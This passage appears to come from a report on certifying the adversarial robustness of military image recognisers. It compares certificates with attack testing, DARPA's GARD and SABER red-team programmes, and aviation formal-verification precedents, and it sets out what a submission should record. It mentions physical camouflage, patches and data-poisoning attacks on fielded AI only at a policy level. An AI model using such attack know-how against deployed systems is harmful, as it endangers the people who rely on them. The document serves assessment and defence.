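B has the higher certified accuracy, but A is the better choice if the authority considers a wrongful firing more than 2.5 times as bad as a missed tank. This comparison uses worst-case figures, which assume that the opponent succeeds on every frame without a guarantee. The authority should decide how to weigh the two errors before it sees the results, and adjust the figures if the weapon will meet a different mix of tanks and other vehicles than the test set contains.

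For an air-defence system, missing a missile can mean losing a ship and its crew, so a missed threat may be a worse error than a false alarm. If the system abstains, the decision could then pass to an operator or a simpler system. The guidebook describes an architecture of this kind, in which a monitor switches from a high-performing learned component to a less capable one known to be safe. The authority would also have to test the monitor and the fallback, and an opponent who can force abstentions can choose when the weapon relies on the fallback.

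### The dispute over proof as evidence

The Pentagon's developmental testing guidebook presents formal methods, which are mathematically rigorous ways of checking whether a system has a stated property, as a complement to physical testing. The Department says that, where these methods apply, they give more confidence than experiments can, and that early proofs may make some later tests unnecessary. But it also considers their application to machine learning "largely a research area" and warns that testers need real expertise to use them.

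The invented case suggests that certificates can complement attack testing. The testers can stop attacking the 610 certified frames, except to check the certificates, and spend the time on the 130 that remain open. The certificates don't reduce the need for field trials with paint or patches, because ℓ2 bounds don't cover those attacks. The guidebook's judgement about research dates from February 2025, and verifiers have improved since then. But the best tool in the 2026 competition left more than a third of the small vision-transformer cases unsettled, so the judgement remains fair for large recognisers.

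A proof about a recogniser depends on a threat model, which won't include a camouflage pattern that nobody imagined. In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, both former White House cybersecurity officials, argue that a proof guarantees the intended behaviour even in conditions that nobody has imagined. They compare testing to checking a chain link by link, whereas a proof covers a chain of any length. They are right that testing can't cover every attack. But they also explain that a proof starts from stated rules, such as how much force the chain must withstand, and for a recogniser the threat model is one of these rules.

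Engineers have used formal proofs on software whose correct behaviour they can specify precisely. DARPA used proofs to secure a quadcopter's flight software, which expert teams then failed to hack, and Amazon uses mathematical reasoning on its cloud infrastructure. An image recogniser is different because nobody can write a formula over 150,528 pixel values that is true exactly when a picture shows a tank. Robustness certificates avoid this difficulty by comparing the recogniser with itself. They prove that its answer is constant, but not that it is correct.

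The Senate Armed Services Committee has also asked for more proof, but for ordinary code. In its report for fiscal 2026, quoted in the Pentagon slides *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), the committee asks for a strategy to move DARPA's formal methods into production, because mathematical guarantees "in software code" can prove that exploitable vulnerabilities are absent. Shull lists the obstacles as a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, a lack of clear policy and the difficulty of fitting specialised tools into ordinary development. He proposes five levels of assurance, from an automatically extracted description of a system's architecture up to proofs of security against a defined threat model. None of the levels is specific to learned models.

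Proofs about code would still help a weapon with a learned recogniser. A flaw in the software that decodes the video could let an intruder change the label without altering any pixels, and a robustness certificate would not cover that. Shull's third level is a "memory safety certificate", which rules out one common class of such flaws. An accreditation file may therefore contain two documents called certificates, one about code and one about images, and neither can replace the other because they support different claims.

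Cullen and colleagues object that certificates can cover wrong answers. They also warn that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", because a user who trusts them may see no need for other protection.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates with a theorem. If an opponent can change each input only by a limited amount, the model's accuracy cannot fall below the share of inputs from the original distribution that it labels correctly with a certificate. The theorem assumes that images of different classes are far enough apart that no permitted change can turn an image of one class into a genuine image of another. This assumption is easy to accept at a radius of 0.5, because repainting or replacing a 60-by-30-pixel vehicle typically changes an image by about 22.

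The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. The theorem applies to a test set with known labels, which is what an authority has before fielding, while the warning about wrong answers applies to live frames, whose true labels nobody knows. Whether officials would relax other safeguards depends on how people behave, which a theorem cannot establish. That risk is real if a submission contains only the words "certified robust". It is much smaller if the authority writes the claim in full, as in the invented case, and still requires tests with physical patches and paint.

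### What the Pentagon's programmes use

DARPA's programme on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It sought theoretical foundations for finding weaknesses in machine learning and making it more robust, according to *GARD* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The tools the programme shared with other researchers were for testing. One was Armory, a testbed where researchers try their defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.

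GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024), and DARPA had already passed some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. An Armory score is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

DARPA's SABER programme produces the same kind of evidence in a much more relevant setting, because it attacks battlefield systems under realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have usually tried their attacks in well-controlled surroundings, and the security risks of fielded military AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, which plays the enemy, to assess autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

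The exercise is better suited to assessing the whole weapon than a certificate for one recogniser is. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the team will have to consider effects on several sensors. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about the system, which should show how far an attack depends on that knowledge.

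BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Contracts of this size will not pay for trials of every target in every season, so SABER's results will probably show that particular attacks work, but not how often.

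The Pentagon, DARPA and contractor documents discussed here contain no example of a developer offering a robustness certificate to a weapons authority. Such a submission would probably be classified or commercially confidential, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists, but it leaves developers with no published decision to follow.

Congress's latest defence act may lead to a standard. Section 1533 creates a team to write a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The team could require certified accuracy alongside accuracy under attack. Section 1507 helps protect the supply of attack results by barring the Secretary of Defense from eliminating certain red teams that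 support operational tests unless he first provides a certification to Congress.

### Precedents in aviation

Publicly documented work has gone further in civil aviation. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, reported on using formal methods for machine learning. Their example, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, is a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. They used formal methods and statistics to check the quality of the network's data, its stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended.

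The precedent is encouraging but limited. The network's output guides maintenance on the ground, so a wrong estimate doesn't immediately endanger a flight. In the report, EASA recommends no particular tool and concludes that formal methods need further research before they can handle models with many inputs. A camera recogniser is such a model. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later project, also leaves practicable ways of showing compliance to further research.

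Aircraft researchers have had clearer results with collision avoidance. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, presented a check that he, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev made of a Boeing network with the verifier Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* reports a similar study of two Boeing systems with another verifier, Venus, which found either conditions for safe operation or counterexamples.

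These proofs cover hazards that a pilot would recognise, because the inputs are quantities such as distance and direction. The region "closer than 2,750 metres, same heading" describes a real situation in the air, whereas an ℓ2 ball around a photograph does not. A weapons authority could reasonably ask for proofs of this kind for a drone's collision-avoidance or flight-control network while treating certificates for its camera recogniser as supporting evidence. The counterexample was also useful because it gave the engineers a specific fault to correct before anyone flew the system.

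### What a submission must state

Kapusta and colleagues call for revalidation at intervals or whenever something important changes. Revalidation is possible only if the file records exactly what the developer proved. The table lists the items to record, with entries for the invented case. A file hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Item | Entry in the invented case | What the authority can check with it |
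|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Any change to the recorded frame up to a stated ℓ2 size, pixel values from 0 to 1; no patches, tampered training data or changes to other sensors | Which attacks still need testing |
| Radius | 0.5 on 610 of 1,000 frames, all at σ = 0.5; abstentions counted separately for tanks and other vehicles | Whether one classifier achieved all the figures |
| Physical meaning | A third of a grey level on every value, or about 2 levels on a vehicle of 60 by 30 pixels; a repaint has a size of about 22 | Whether any expected camouflage falls within the radius |
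| Confidence | 0.00001 chance of error per frame; 100,000 copies, fixed in advance | Whether the certificates hold together, and whether the developer drew noise again after a poor result |
| Test-image source | Separate encounters, withheld by government testers; numbers by terrain, season, range and vehicle type | Where the percentage applies, and which conditions have too few frames |
| Exact model version | File hashes for the denoiser and recogniser; preprocessing steps, noise level and voting rule | Whether the weapon runs the classifier that the developer certified |
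| Arithmetic | Number format, processor, software library and batch size on the weapon; noise drawn in whole grey levels | Whether rounding could make the certificates false |
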